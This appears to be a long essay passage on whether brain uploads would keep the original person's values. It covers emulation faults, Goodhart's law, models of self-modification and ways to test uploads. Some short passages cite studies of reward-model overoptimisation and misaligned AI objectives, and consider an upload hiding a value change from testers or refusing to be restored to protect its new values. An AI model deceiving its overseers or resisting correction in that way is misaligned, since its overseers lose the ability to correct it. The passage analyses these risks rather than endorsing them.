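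A wrong signal from the body can also cause mania or psychosis. In 1972 the Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program reported psychiatric reactions in hospital patients taking prednisone, a synthetic relative of the stress hormone cortisol. They occurred in 1.3% of patients on up to 40 milligrams a day, 4.6% on 41 to 80, and 18.4% on higher doses. If an upload's simulated body released too much cortisol, her risk might rise similarly. Even on the highest doses, most patients had no such reaction, so a project that tested an excessive cortisol setting on two or three uploads could easily conclude that it was safe.

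Flattened motivation is harder to see, partly because testing can hide it. Dominique Laplane and colleagues (1984) described patients with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help start and select actions. When left alone, the patients did almost nothing and reported few thoughts. They could carry out quite complex tasks when someone prompted them, and their intelligence was largely normal. An upload in this state might answer every question correctly because each question gave her the prompt she could no longer give herself. To detect the fault, the builders would have to watch what she did when nobody was prompting her.

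The least visible changes would look like ordinary differences between people. Ralph Adolphs, Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio (1998) showed photographs of strangers to three people with damage on both sides of the brain to the amygdala, a structure that helps detect threats. These three rated the strangers as more trustworthy and approachable than other people did, especially the faces that others trusted least. A stranger who met an emulated woman with similar damage might find her friendly. Someone who had known the original woman as cautious might worry, but only after seeing the emulation trust the wrong person.

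Correcting a visible fault could also turn it into a less visible one. Suppose an upload wakes up manic and her builders lower her dopamine signalling a little at a time. Her racing speech and sleeplessness might stop while she was still somewhat too confident and too fond of risk. She would then seem well, and the builders would have no obvious reason to lower the signalling further. The same could happen with any fault that builders correct gradually until the symptoms disappear, so this gives the debugging argument some support that does not depend on anatomy.

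### Inherited disorder and faulty construction

Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that even a perfect emulation could develop a mental disorder, so not every disorder in an upload would be the builders' fault. Their argument has three premises: all mental functions are functions of the brain, human brains have a propensity for mental disorder, and a whole brain emulation by definition reproduces all the brain's functions. An emulation of a healthy person would therefore have the same propensity for disorder as that person.

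The conclusion almost follows from the definition of emulation, and the two concede that it is only as sound as the assumptions they take from Sandberg and Bostrom. It concerns whether uploads can fall ill, so it can't be used to estimate how often they would. Some disorders also depend on the body, through hormones or inflammation, and an upload's simulated body could make these more or less likely than they were for the original person.

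Good mental health does not prove that an upload is a faithful copy. Builders who assumed it did might keep adjusting an upload until she could not become ill. If she could no longer become depressed after her daughter's death, she might have lost part of her love for her daughter. If the original person was prone to depression, removing that tendency might be kind, but it would be a treatment rather than the repair of a scanning error, and the upload should be able to refuse it.

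Krzanowski and Krzanowski also mention that flaws in construction could cause disorders, but they don't discuss this further. Of the sources of disorder, such flaws matter most for value distortion, and they would be difficult to distinguish from inherited disorder in any one upload. Suppose that 12 of every 100 comparable living people would become ill within a year, and that 20 of the first 100 uploads do. The eight or so extra cases could be due to faults, the shock of being uploaded or chance, but we couldn't tell from the totals which cases those were.

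The pattern of illness across uploads would be more informative. The originals would have different genes and histories, so their inherited disorders should differ. If uploads of unrelated people all became suspicious of their families in the third week, the most likely cause would be something they shared, such as an equation or a simulated body. A fault in one person's scan would not produce this pattern, so builders could instead look for a family history of the illness or rescan the preserved tissue, if any remained.

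### Would a working emulation be human in character?

The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future society of emulations. His emulations fall in love, make friends and compete for status much as people do now. He argues that the brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a brain cell that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from the far more numerous parts that do not. If builders model the signal-carrying parts of each type of cell and connect them correctly, the emulation should behave like the original, even if nobody understands how it works.

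On this view, an emulation that worked at all would probably work for the same reasons as the original, and would have her character as well as her skills. Hanson also expects that people would find such a complicated system hard to redesign and would make only small adjustments, which would leave fewer chances to create an alien mind by accident.

Byrnes associates Hanson with the view that builders could emulate a brain without understanding it, and he doubts that they could. Part of his evidence is that the oxytocin neurons sent their crucial signals by a route researchers did not expect. Hanson could reply that a good cell model would include these chemical signals too. But builders would still have to discover which details carry signals, and they would make the mistakes discussed here whenever they left one out.

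The reliability of brains, which Hanson's argument depends on, also has limits. Brains could evolve to tolerate problems they often met, such as noise, fever and the loss of scattered cells, but they had no chance to evolve tolerance for the same small error in every cell of one type. Drugs come closest to causing that kind of error, and some patients who take them develop compulsive gambling or emotional blunting while remaining recognizably human.

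Hanson could therefore be right that working emulations would be recognisably human, even if many of them had distorted values. In the economy he imagines, employers make enormous numbers of copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They would soon discard an upload who was manic or apathetic, but they could easily keep one who worked well and no longer missed her children, and every copy of her would have the same fault.

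## Would enhancement make a small distortion larger?

An upload is software, so she or her builders could try to make her more capable than the original person was. They might enhance her by running her faster, enlarging her memory or changing how she reasons. If a fault has already left her slightly less concerned about other people, enhancement could make things worse in four ways.

| What happens | Invented example | Does it need an existing distortion? |
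|---|---|---|
| The same distortion acts with more power | She is as careless as before, but now runs a large company | Yes |
| She pursues slightly wrong values more effectively | She finds a plan that is excellent for her work and ruinous for everyone else | Yes |
| She changes herself, guided by those values | She gives up some of her remaining sympathy for better concentration | Yes |
| The enhancement itself does new damage | A change meant to improve her memory also makes her bitter | No |

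Nobody has enhanced an upload, so the evidence comes from mathematics about simplified agents, a few experiments on AI systems and animals, and comparisons with people.

### The same distortion with more power

In the casino example, a wrong receptor value lowered the weight an upload gave to costs from 0.60 to 0.48. Suppose someone offers her a business deal with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 10. The original person would have valued it at 5 − 0.60 × 10, or −1, and refused. The upload values it at 5 − 0.48 × 10, or 0.2, and accepts. If she later controls a hundred times as much money, a similar deal has a benefit of 500 and a cost of 1,000. She accepts that too, and the mistake does a hundred times the damage, although the weight she gives to costs is still 0.48.

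Speed and copying would have similar effects. An upload running at 100 times human speed could make a century's worth of decisions in a year. A thousand copies of her would all err in the same direction, whereas the mistakes of a thousand different people would partly offset one another.

One reply is that people already differ in their values, and a slightly less caring upload would still be well within the normal range. The differences between people may be much larger than a small distortion. Suppose concern for others has a standard deviation of 15 points among people, and emulation adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation among uploads is then √(15² + 5²), or about 15.8 points, only slightly more than among the originals. Builders who wanted kind uploads would gain more by choosing kind people than by improving the emulation. But a systematic error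 that lowered every upload's concern by 10 points would make even the kindest people less kind as uploads.

The reply also assumes that an ordinary person could safely hold the same power. *3. Uploading*, an essay from a series on AI and ethics, argues that most could not. Having human desires doesn't make people care much about the desires of strangers, and the essay gives Stalin as an example. Laws and police can usually restrain such people because nobody is vastly cleverer than everyone else, but an enhanced upload might be. If the essay is right, being within the normal human range is too low a standard for an upload with superhuman power, and a perfect emulation of someone who cares little about strangers could be more dangerous than a slightly faulty emulation of someone who cares about them a lot.

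### Goodhart's law

Enhancement could also make an upload better at getting what she wants. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people rely on them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here the upload's values are the measure, and the original's values are the goal. If the two nearly agree, most things the upload wants are things the original would have wanted. But an upload who searches thoroughly for whatever she wants most may find the cases where they disagree.

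*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen and says the effect matters more as more power goes into pursuing the measure.

The mildest kind is regressional. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, the options that score highest tend to have lucky noise as well as real merit. If the noise varies as much as the merit, an option that scores 10 points above average can be expected to be only 5 points better than average. It is still a good choice, and anyone who knows about the noise can allow for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as probably the easiest kind to overcome.

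In the extremal kind, the search reaches options so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds, just as a straight line can fit a short piece of a curve well but miss the rest badly. *Embedded Agency* warns that this kind can appear suddenly as a system grows more capable. It is especially relevant to enhancement because builders would have tested the upload while she could reach only ordinary options.

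The causal kind arises when someone changes the measure without changing what it measures. An upload who feels guilty about neglecting her sister could edit out the guilt instead of visiting. In the adversarial kind, someone else exploits the difference between the measure and what it measures. A fraudster who discovered that an upload trusted strangers too readily could tailor offers to her, and would have more reason to do so once she was rich.

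### A misweighted value and a missing one

How much harm this does depends on what sort of mistake the upload's values contain. Suppose the original cares equally about her work and about other people. If she spends x on her work and y on other people, her satisfaction is

U = 0.5 ln x + 0.5 ln y

The logarithm, ln, makes each doubling of x or y worth the same amount, so the more she has spent on something, the less another pound adds. She does best by dividing her resources equally.

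A distorted upload gives her work a weight of 0.55 and other people 0.45, so she spends 55% of her resources on work and 45% on others. U is about 0.005 lower by the original's standard, the same as if she had divided her money correctly but lost 0.5% of it. This percentage is the same whether she has a hundred pounds or a hundred billion. The loss in pounds grows with her wealth, but her spending stays split 55 to 45.

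| Weight on other people | Loss by the original's standard, as a share of her resources |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.5% |
| 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 13% |
| 0.10 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 80% |
| 0 | 100% |

If the weight is zero, she spends nothing on other people, however rich she becomes. The logarithm of y falls without limit as y approaches zero, so no amount spent on her work can make up for it. Lacking a value entirely is therefore a very different fault from slightly underweighting it.

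An emulation fault would more often weaken a value than remove it. Even the patients with frontal damage, who had lost much of their sympathy, still knew the moral rules. But a very small weight on a value is nearly as bad as none, as the row for 0.01 shows.

A fault could also change the shape of a value. Suppose both weights are correct, but the upload gets a tiny extra reward from her work that never fades, so she maximises

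0.5 ln x + 0.5 ln y + 0.001x

| Total resources | Share spent on other people | Loss by the original's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 96% |

She is almost indistinguishable from the original when she has 100 units to spend, but with a million she spends almost everything on her work. The extra term was always present, but it was too small to matter at the scale where her builders knew her. This is an extremal Goodhart effect. Such a fault is biologically plausible because brain damage can weaken the signal that someone has had enough, as it did with Henry Molaison's hunger.

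These calculations are only illustrations, because nobody knows the weights or the shape of a real person's values. A logarithm is also an unusually harsh assumption, because it falls without limit as y approaches zero. If the people the upload neglected could look after themselves, y would stay well above zero and the loss would have a limit.

### What happens to the values left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about missing values. In its model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine pursues a target that includes only some of those things. If the machine's changes to the world eventually settle down, everything the target leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level, because the machine could use up whatever remained to get slightly more of something in the target.

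Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to pursue only the first two. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 for each. If no score can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 for each of the first two and zero for the others, a total of about 14.1. The total first rises for a while, then falls. An enhanced upload with a missing value might similarly do a lot of good at first, and her builders could take this as proof that the enhancement had worked.

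A total of 14.1 is disappointing but not disastrous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss can grow without limit. Something left out of the machine's target must be able to fall very low, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or unacceptable. Under these conditions, a more careful machine does not avoid the loss, because the fault is in its target.

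The paper proposes either that the machine leave everything outside its target unchanged, or that people revise the target often, each time choosing what matters most at that point. Regular revision works in the paper's model only if the machine never wastes resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. If the machine might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

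For an upload, regular revision would mean letting someone who knew the original person correct her priorities. If she ran at 100 times human speed, she would live through more than three months while waiting a day for a reply. She would also have to accept the correction, and she might resent it more than a machine would.

### When a small error stays small

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if an agent's error has a fixed limit for every possible course of action, the resulting loss has a limit too, so a small distortion does not necessarily lead to disaster. Suppose an upload's judgement of any option is never off by more than 3 points on a 100-point scale. She might rate both a perfect option and one worth 94 at 97, but she would never prefer anything worth less than 94 to the perfect option, however cleverly she searched. It is hard to know, though, whether the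 limit holds for every option. Builders can see her errors only in the cases they test, and she might make much larger ones about options that she could not have found before enhancement.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of over-optimising depends largely on how common very large errors are. For example, suppose that an upload's options are really worth between 0 and 10 points, and that she usually misjudges them by at most 1. But she overrates one option in 10,000, chosen at random, by 20 to 1,000 points.

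If she considers only ten options, there is a 0.1% chance that one of them is wildly overrated, so she will almost always pick something good, usually worth 8 or more. If enhancement lets her consider 100,000 options, about ten will be wildly overrated, and she will pick one of those. Its real worth is about 5 on average, no better than a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising is merely useless. In the strong version it is harmful, as it would be here if the worst options were also the most overrated. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that the strong version can be catastrophic, with the expected result getting worse without limit.

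Ordinary people judge the value of most foods and pastimes about right, but chemists who searched through many compounds found a few, such as heroin, that people come to want far more than the benefits justify. No one knows whether faults in an emulation would produce errors like this. Neurons can fire only so fast, which limits how attractive an incorrect receptor parameter could make anything seem. An artificial module added during enhancement might not have that limit.

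*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that a misstatement of human values can be catastrophic however small it is. The catastrophic misstatement looks contrived, though, because it matches the true values almost everywhere and goes wrong only around the worst possible outcome. The proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a mistake, a limit acknowledged in the paper. A wrong receptor density seems unlikely to produce one, since it would affect thousands of everyday choices as well as the rating of one terrible outcome.

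*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches the gloomier conclusion that a sufficiently capable agent of any kind will cause a catastrophe if it maximises a description of people's goals that is not astronomically detailed. But if the agent's abilities are limited enough, even a crude description can improve on the present state of the world. An upload is in a better position because she has a copy of the original's brain, which holds the original's values in vastly more detail than anyone could write down. The result could still apply to her if the detail missing from the copy were concentrated in one important place, such as the circuits that sustain sympathy.

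Experiments on AI systems have found the same rise and fall. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) used one AI model's ratings of written answers as the true goal. They trained other models to imitate those ratings, then optimised answers to get high ratings from the imitators. The true ratings rose at first, then fell as the optimisation continued. Training the imitators on more data generally improved the results. This suggests that a more faithful emulation could be enhanced further before the harm began, though an imitator of ratings is much simpler than a person.

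All these results concern agents that pursue a single score as hard as they can, and people rarely behave like that. A woman who wants to succeed at work also gets tired, keeps promises out of habit and stops when things are good enough. An upload of her would inherit these limits along with her values. The risk from Goodhart's law therefore depends heavily on what an enhancement changes. Better memory might leave her as easily satisfied as before, but removing boredom and fatigue to make her more productive could make her behave much more like the agents in the theorems.

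### Choosing what to become

An upload who can edit her own brain might also use slightly wrong values to decide what to change. An agent that cares about something normally has a reason to keep caring about it, because otherwise its future self would stop pursuing it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) starts from an earlier proof that the ability to self-modify does not harm a perfectly rational agent, then studies agents with four flaws. Slightly wrong values, a wrong picture of the world and a wrong rate of discounting the future each cause misalignment that does not grow over time. The fourth flaw, sometimes failing to choose the best action, can make misalignment grow exponentially.

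By this account, a slightly distorted upload who always chose the best action would keep her distortion at about its present size. But no human always chooses the best action, so even a perfect emulation would have this dangerous flaw.

A person's sympathy and reasoning also use some of the same circuits, so she might have to give up some of one to improve the other. Suppose each of a series of enhancements would improve her thinking by an amount she values at 4.5 points, but reduce her concern for other people by 5 points. She minds that loss in proportion to the concern she still has. The original person, with a concern of 100, would count the loss as 5 and refuse the first enhancement. An upload with a concern of 88 would count it as 5 × 0.88, or 4.4, and accept. Her concern would then be 83, so she would count the next loss as only 4.15. After ten enhancements, her concern would be 38.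 The distortion would have grown from 12 points to 62, because it was just large enough to make her accept the first enhancement.

Scott Alexander tells a similar story in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), in which someone pays Gandhi to take pills that each make him slightly more willing to kill. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept. Alexander proposes that Gandhi set a limit beforehand and arrange a painful penalty for passing it. The original person could do the same for her upload before the scan, but the limit would hold only if the upload could not remove the penalty.

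### Could she repair herself?

The most hopeful reply is that a more intelligent upload would be better at finding her own faults. Her brain would also be easier to study than a biological one, since Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* notes that anyone studying an emulated brain can inspect everything inside it, repeat a computation exactly, and run two versions of a component side by side. An upload who suspected that her dopamine receptors were emulated incorrectly could trace how they affected a decision, adjust them in a copy of herself, and see what the copy decided.

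This reply assumes that she wants to be repaired, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that. She judges her values with the same brain that may be faulty. She is most likely to seek repair if the fault has changed her feelings but not her convictions. A mother who no longer enjoyed her daughter's company, but still believed that she ought to love her, would have a reason to look for the cause. If she saw nothing wrong with the change, she might use her intelligence to defend it.

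Greater reasoning ability sometimes makes people's biases larger. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) gave about 1,100 Americans a table of invented results and asked what it showed. When the results concerned gun control, people who were good with numbers were more divided along political lines than people who weren't, apparently because they used their skill mainly when the obvious answer was unwelcome. The finding weakens the assumption that intelligence reliably corrects bias, but attempts to repeat it have had mixed results, so it doesn't show that intelligence generally makes bias worse.

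A simple model shows how much the balance between repair and amplification could matter over many rounds of enhancement. Let d be the upload's distortion, e the new distortion that each round adds, and k the net effect of a round on the distortion she already has:

d(next) = k × d + e

If each round magnifies the existing distortion by 20% and she then repairs a third of it, k is 1.2 × 2/3, or 0.8. If she repairs only a twelfth, k is 1.2 × 11/12, or 1.1. The table starts from a flawless upload and sets e to 1.

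| Rounds of enhancement | Distortion if k = 0.8 | Distortion if k = 1 | Distortion if k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 57.3 |

When k is 0.8, the distortion settles at 5, the level at which she repairs as much in each round as the round adds. When k is 1.1, it grows by more each round. A starting distortion of 10 falls to about 5 after 20 rounds when k is 0.8, but grows to about 125 when k is 1.1. A poor emulation with good repair could therefore end up closer to the original than a perfect emulation with poor repair.

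The model is another illustration. Nobody has measured k or e, and neither would stay constant. Greater intelligence might lower k by making repairs easier, but a growing distortion might raise it by weakening her wish to repair anything. After five rounds the outcomes are still only a few points apart, so builders who could not measure distortion precisely might be unable to tell which outcome they were heading toward.

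### Damage from the enhancement itself

Enhancement could distort the values of even a perfectly emulated person. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives one reason to expect side effects, known as Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain would have made people more intelligent without a drawback, it would probably have evolved already. So a change that raises intelligence probably either has some drawback for survival and reproduction or is one that evolution could not have produced.

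Some of those drawbacks would not matter for an upload, such as a larger brain's need for more food and the danger it adds to birth. But evolution also favoured people who cared for their children and got on with their neighbours, so a change might have failed to spread because it weakened these motives. By this reasoning, builders should worry less about extra memory or computing power than about changes to the balance between existing circuits. Benson-Tilsen also points out that people may value different things from those evolution selected for, and may accept some trade-offs that it selected against.

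In one case, enhancing memory in mice had an unwelcome side effect. Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues (1999) gave mice extra copies of a gene for NR2B, a part of the NMDA receptor, and found that they learned and remembered better in several tests. Feng Wei and colleagues (2001) then found that such mice responded more strongly to lasting pain from inflammation, though not to brief pain. Tests of memory alone would not have detected this side effect.

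The evidence from people is weaker. Aurora LePort and colleagues (2012) studied 11 people who could recall what they did on almost any day of their adult lives, and found that they had more obsessive tendencies than other people. An exceptional memory may make people dwell on the past, or they may remember the past better because they dwell on it. If the first explanation is right, an upload with a perfect memory might find it harder to forgive.

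Running an upload faster would change her life, though it seems safer because it leaves every circuit as it was. At 100 times human speed, a week between her sister's visits would feel like nearly two years, and during a visit she would wait about 40 seconds for each word. She might grow distant from her sister even if the emulation had no faults. If builders sped up her brain but not her simulated body, a stress hormone that normally clears in an hour would seem to her to last four days. If the rules for updating her synapses were wrong, two weeks of the resulting drift would take less than three and a half hours on the builders' clock.

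Any enhancement also takes the emulation outside the conditions in which its builders tested it. Because of degeneracy, a circuit with the wrong parameters can behave correctly until something disturbs it, and an enhancement is a large disturbance. Apparent new damage might therefore be an old fault that had never shown before. In that case, removing the enhancement would hide the fault again without repairing it.

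Builders could save a copy of the upload before each change and restore her from it if something went wrong. This is probably the best protection against new damage, but it depends on someone noticing the damage and having the authority to restore her. If the upload controls the saved copies and likes her new values, she may refuse to be restored. Restoring her also would not undo anything she had done since the copy was saved, and the copy would still contain any distortion she had before enhancement began.

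Restoring a saved copy also raises a moral problem. An upload who had lived for a year since the last saved copy would lose that year, including any friendships she had made, and she might regard this as a kind of death. *3. Uploading* predicts that copies of a person could merge if they had diverged only slightly. If so, she might keep some of the year's memories, but they could bring back part of the distortion.

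### Uploads that check one another

A group of uploads could require several members to approve each enhancement or major decision. Suppose three uploads review a harmful plan and each has a 90% chance of noticing the harm. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 times. But if there is a 5% chance that they all share a blind spot for that kind of harm, they miss it about 5% of the time, and adding more reviewers barely helps.

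Mutual checking therefore works best against faults that differ from one upload to the next, such as tracing errors. It works badly against a wrong equation that every member of the group shares, and it hardly works among copies of one person. Builders could improve it by choosing people with different characters to upload and by using models from teams that made different simplifications.

The checkers must also understand what they are checking. An unenhanced upload might be a trustworthy judge of kindness but unable to follow an enhanced upload's plan. *3. Uploading* expects uploads to compete as people do, and warns that one who became much cleverer than the rest could dominate them. If the whole group agreed to be enhanced together in small steps, no member would be far ahead, though each would have a reason to break the agreement and go first.

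### Declining enhancement

An upload could also choose not to be enhanced. She would then avoid any damage from enhancement and have no reason to trade away her sympathy. She could use AI systems for problems too hard for a human mind.

This would not remove the other two dangers. An upload who directed powerful AI systems would still have great power, and the systems would carry out her slightly wrong wishes. Goodhart's law would also apply, whether she searched through 100,000 options herself or an AI system searched for her and presented the one she was likely to prefer. She would be safer if the system also warned her when a plan would have shocked the original person, but someone would have to design it to do that.

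Relying on AI assumes that the AI is trustworthy. *3. Uploading* argues that people should not allow any enhanced uploads until they have built AI that is reliably on their side. It says this AI should be at least twice as intelligent as the most intelligent upload and should enforce the law among uploads. People would have much less need to enhance anyone once they had such an AI. They might want an enhanced upload precisely because they lacked one and trusted a human mind more than the AI they had.

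Refusing enhancement also becomes harder if others accept it. An upload who refused might lose her work to one who accepted, and a country that banned enhancement might fear a rival that allowed it. Refusing would protect the upload's own values, but unless the others also had to refuse, the most powerful uploads would be those who had accepted.

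## How could anyone check that an upload has kept its values?

Builders could test a person before the scan, give the upload the same tests afterwards, and compare the results. Linssen and Koene propose doing this at every level, from the firing of neurons to memory, skill and social behaviour. The results should match closely, even where the person did badly. If she was dyslexic, her upload should be dyslexic too, and an upload that read much better than she did would be less faithful.

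They warn that even a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient. There is no standard set, and nobody has settled which scores would be good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that the field lacks standard ways to evaluate an emulation, and their own minimum criteria are no substitute. In their report, a "whole brain" model must include at least 90% of the neurons; on their website, it must include 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The human hypothalamus takes up about 0.3% of the brain, so a model could leave it out, along with many of a person's innate drives, and still meet either threshold.

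### Comparing neural activity

Linssen and Koene would compare the upload with the original brain on how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes, and how closely their firing is correlated. They would use these statistics because exact spike times would never match. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, suspects that neural noise could also make an upload's identity diverge from the original's, but a living brain has the same noise.

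For a human, the recordings made before the scan would be coarse. A single point in a functional MRI image averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. If half of those neurons fired too much in the upload and half too little, the average could still look normal. Such images can identify people, though. Emily Finn and colleagues (2015) matched scans of 126 people taken on different days, and were right more than 90% of the time when both scans showed the brain at rest. An upload that passed this test would be more like the original than like any of the other 125 people, but could still differ from the original in ways that mattered.

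Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to include responses to controlled disturbances, which can expose parameters that don't affect activity at rest. Doctors can already mildly disturb a living brain with pulses from a magnetic coil held to the scalp and record its electrical response. Adenauer Casali and colleagues (2013) used the complexity of this response to distinguish conscious from unconscious people. Builders could record the original brain's responses to pulses at dozens of places, then simulate the same pulses in the upload. This would mainly test the cortex, because the coil directly stimulates only tissue near the surface.

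Builders would also struggle to interpret a mismatch. As Asimov Press points out, nobody yet understands how neural firing relates to personality, so builders couldn't tell how much a 3% error in firing rates would reduce an upload's kindness, if at all. EBRAINS's *Test, Build, Apply* (2025) describes Brain-Score, a platform that runs more than 100 neural and behavioural tests on models. The models it discusses predict responses in brain areas for sensation and language, not personal traits such as a woman's loyalty to her sister.

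Behaviour alone would be a poor test of an upload's values, because it may not come from the emulated brain. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that in Eon's demonstration, the program for the fly's body could already produce walking and grooming, so even random signals could have led to fly-like movement. Similarly, if builders patched a human upload's faulty speech area with a trained network, the upload's affectionate words might come from the patch. For the fly, the foundation would check the model's internal activity instead, such as whether its sense of direction works as a living fly's does.

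### Testing the person

Psychologists have many tests of ability that builders could use. In the N-back task, for example, a person watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter shown N steps earlier. Linssen and Koene would add tests of planning, language, movement and personal memories. Such tests would find many faults in ability, but EVR, the accountant who ruined his life after brain surgery, did well on similar ones.

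Tests of values should involve real choices. Before the scan, the original could decide whether to accept money in exchange for a stranger receiving electric shocks, respond to unfair offers, and choose how much of her payment to give away. To test empathy, she could watch someone describe a painful event and rate how the speaker felt from moment to moment, and researchers could compare her ratings with the speaker's own. She should also face choices about the people in her life, such as how much money she would give up to spend a day with her sister, because a general test of warmth could easily miss a change in one relationship.

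Questionnaires are easier to give, but a system can pass them without emulating a brain. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then predicted the participants' answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. An upload could pass even more easily, because she remembers what the original believed. She could give all the right answers about her daughter from memory while feeling much less for her.

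Sandberg and Bostrom describe a "personalized Turing test", in which people who knew the original person try to distinguish that person's responses from the upload's. The test draws on knowledge that no questionnaire contains, but an imitation can fool even experts. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then showed 25 experts on his work one real answer alongside four from the model. The experts picked the real one only 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. A family living with an upload for months would probably do better, because short written answers are easier to fake than months of everyday behavior.

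Builders could also spoil their own tests by adjusting the model until it gave the original person's answers. A match on those questions would then be weak evidence that the upload had kept that person's values. Someone else should keep a large share of the person's answers sealed until the builders have finished.

### How small a change can a test detect?

People's scores vary even when they haven't changed, because of mood, luck and lapses of attention. A test's reliability, r, is the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people when nothing about them has really changed. If scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in each score has a variance of 1 − r. Comparing the original's score with the upload's involves two noisy scores, so the difference has a standard error of

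√(2(1 − r))

At a reliability of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between two test scores is about 0.63 standard deviations. By the usual statistical rule, builders would treat a difference as real only if it were at least 1.96 times that, or about 1.2 standard deviations.

| Reliability | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference that counts as real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.17 | 2.3 |
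| 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.6 |

If a woman of average warmth became 1.2 standard deviations colder, she would be colder than about 88% of people, yet a single comparison would still miss the change about half the time. The change would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations for a single comparison to catch it four times out of five.

Even a reliability of 0.8 may be optimistic. A. Zeynep Enkavi and colleagues (2019) retested 150 people on many measures of self-control. The median reliability was 0.67 for questionnaires but only 0.31 for behavioural tasks. The tests that are harder to pass from memory may therefore also be less reliable.

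Using many tests makes some faults easier to detect than others. Suppose ten tests measure different aspects of warmth, each with a reliability of 0.8 and independent noise. Averaging them lowers the smallest detectable difference to about 0.4 standard deviations, provided the fault affects all ten equally. A battery of tests is therefore good at finding a systematic error that makes an upload colder towards everyone.

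A narrow change that only one test could reveal is much harder to find. With 40 independent tests, a perfect upload would have an 87% chance of failing at least one by luck. If builders tightened the rule to cut that chance to 5%, each test would need a difference of about 2.0.

### What a clean record proves

Some failures are rare but serious, such as betraying a friend for money. If an upload has a probability p of failing in each of n independent trials, she has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of never failing. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on her failure rate:

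p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a betrayal, her true betrayal rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, if she faced ten such temptations a day, she might betray someone about every ten days. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million trials without a betrayal.

The trials must also be independent. Running 300 dilemmas ten times each produces 3,000 results, but if her failures depend mainly on the dilemma, the effective sample size is closer to 300.

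The bound applies only to situations like those in the tests. *Evaluating Foundation Models for the Brain* distinguishes changes in hardware or noise, changes in a brain's state or task, and changes of subject or species. A model that handles one kind of change may not handle the others. An upload who behaved well in thousands of calm conversations might behave differently when exhausted, in love or running a bank.

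Never lying in the tests could even be a sign of a fault. If the original would have lied in 2% of the test situations, a faithful upload would have only about a 0.2% chance of telling no lies in 300 of them. An upload who never lied might be more honest than the original, and her builders would probably welcome the change.

### Once the original is gone

After a destructive scan, the original person can no longer be tested. If the upload's sister notices three years later that the upload seems less forgiving, it will be too late to test how forgiving the original was. Illness and medication also make the original's last months a poor time for testing, so she would do better to start years earlier. She would also do well to keep letters, messages and financial records that show how she made choices when she wasn't being tested.

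Slow changes need a different kind of check, because wrong update rules might take years to show their effects, as dopamine agonists sometimes do. Builders could test the upload every month and look for a trend, which requires no further information from the original. If the test has a reliability of 0.8 and its noise is independent from month to month, a drift of 0.1 standard deviations a month would show as a clear trend after about nine months, and a drift of 0.02 after about 28. Builders would still have to work out the cause of any trend, because ordinary growth also produces trends and repeated testing could change the upload's answers.

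An upload may also hide a change, especially if she expects her builders to alter her or switch her off. Linssen and Koene note that psychologists can detect faking with tests that look for inconsistent or exaggerated answers. Such tests might miss an upload who lies consistently. They also wouldn't help with an upload who hadn't noticed the change, like the gambler who sincerely says she loves her sister.

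Builders would have an advantage over doctors because they could record every neuron in the emulation. They could see how it responded when she heard her sister's voice, without relying on her account. But to tell whether that response had changed, they would need to compare it with the original brain's response, and they would have only coarse recordings of that.

### Practising on animals

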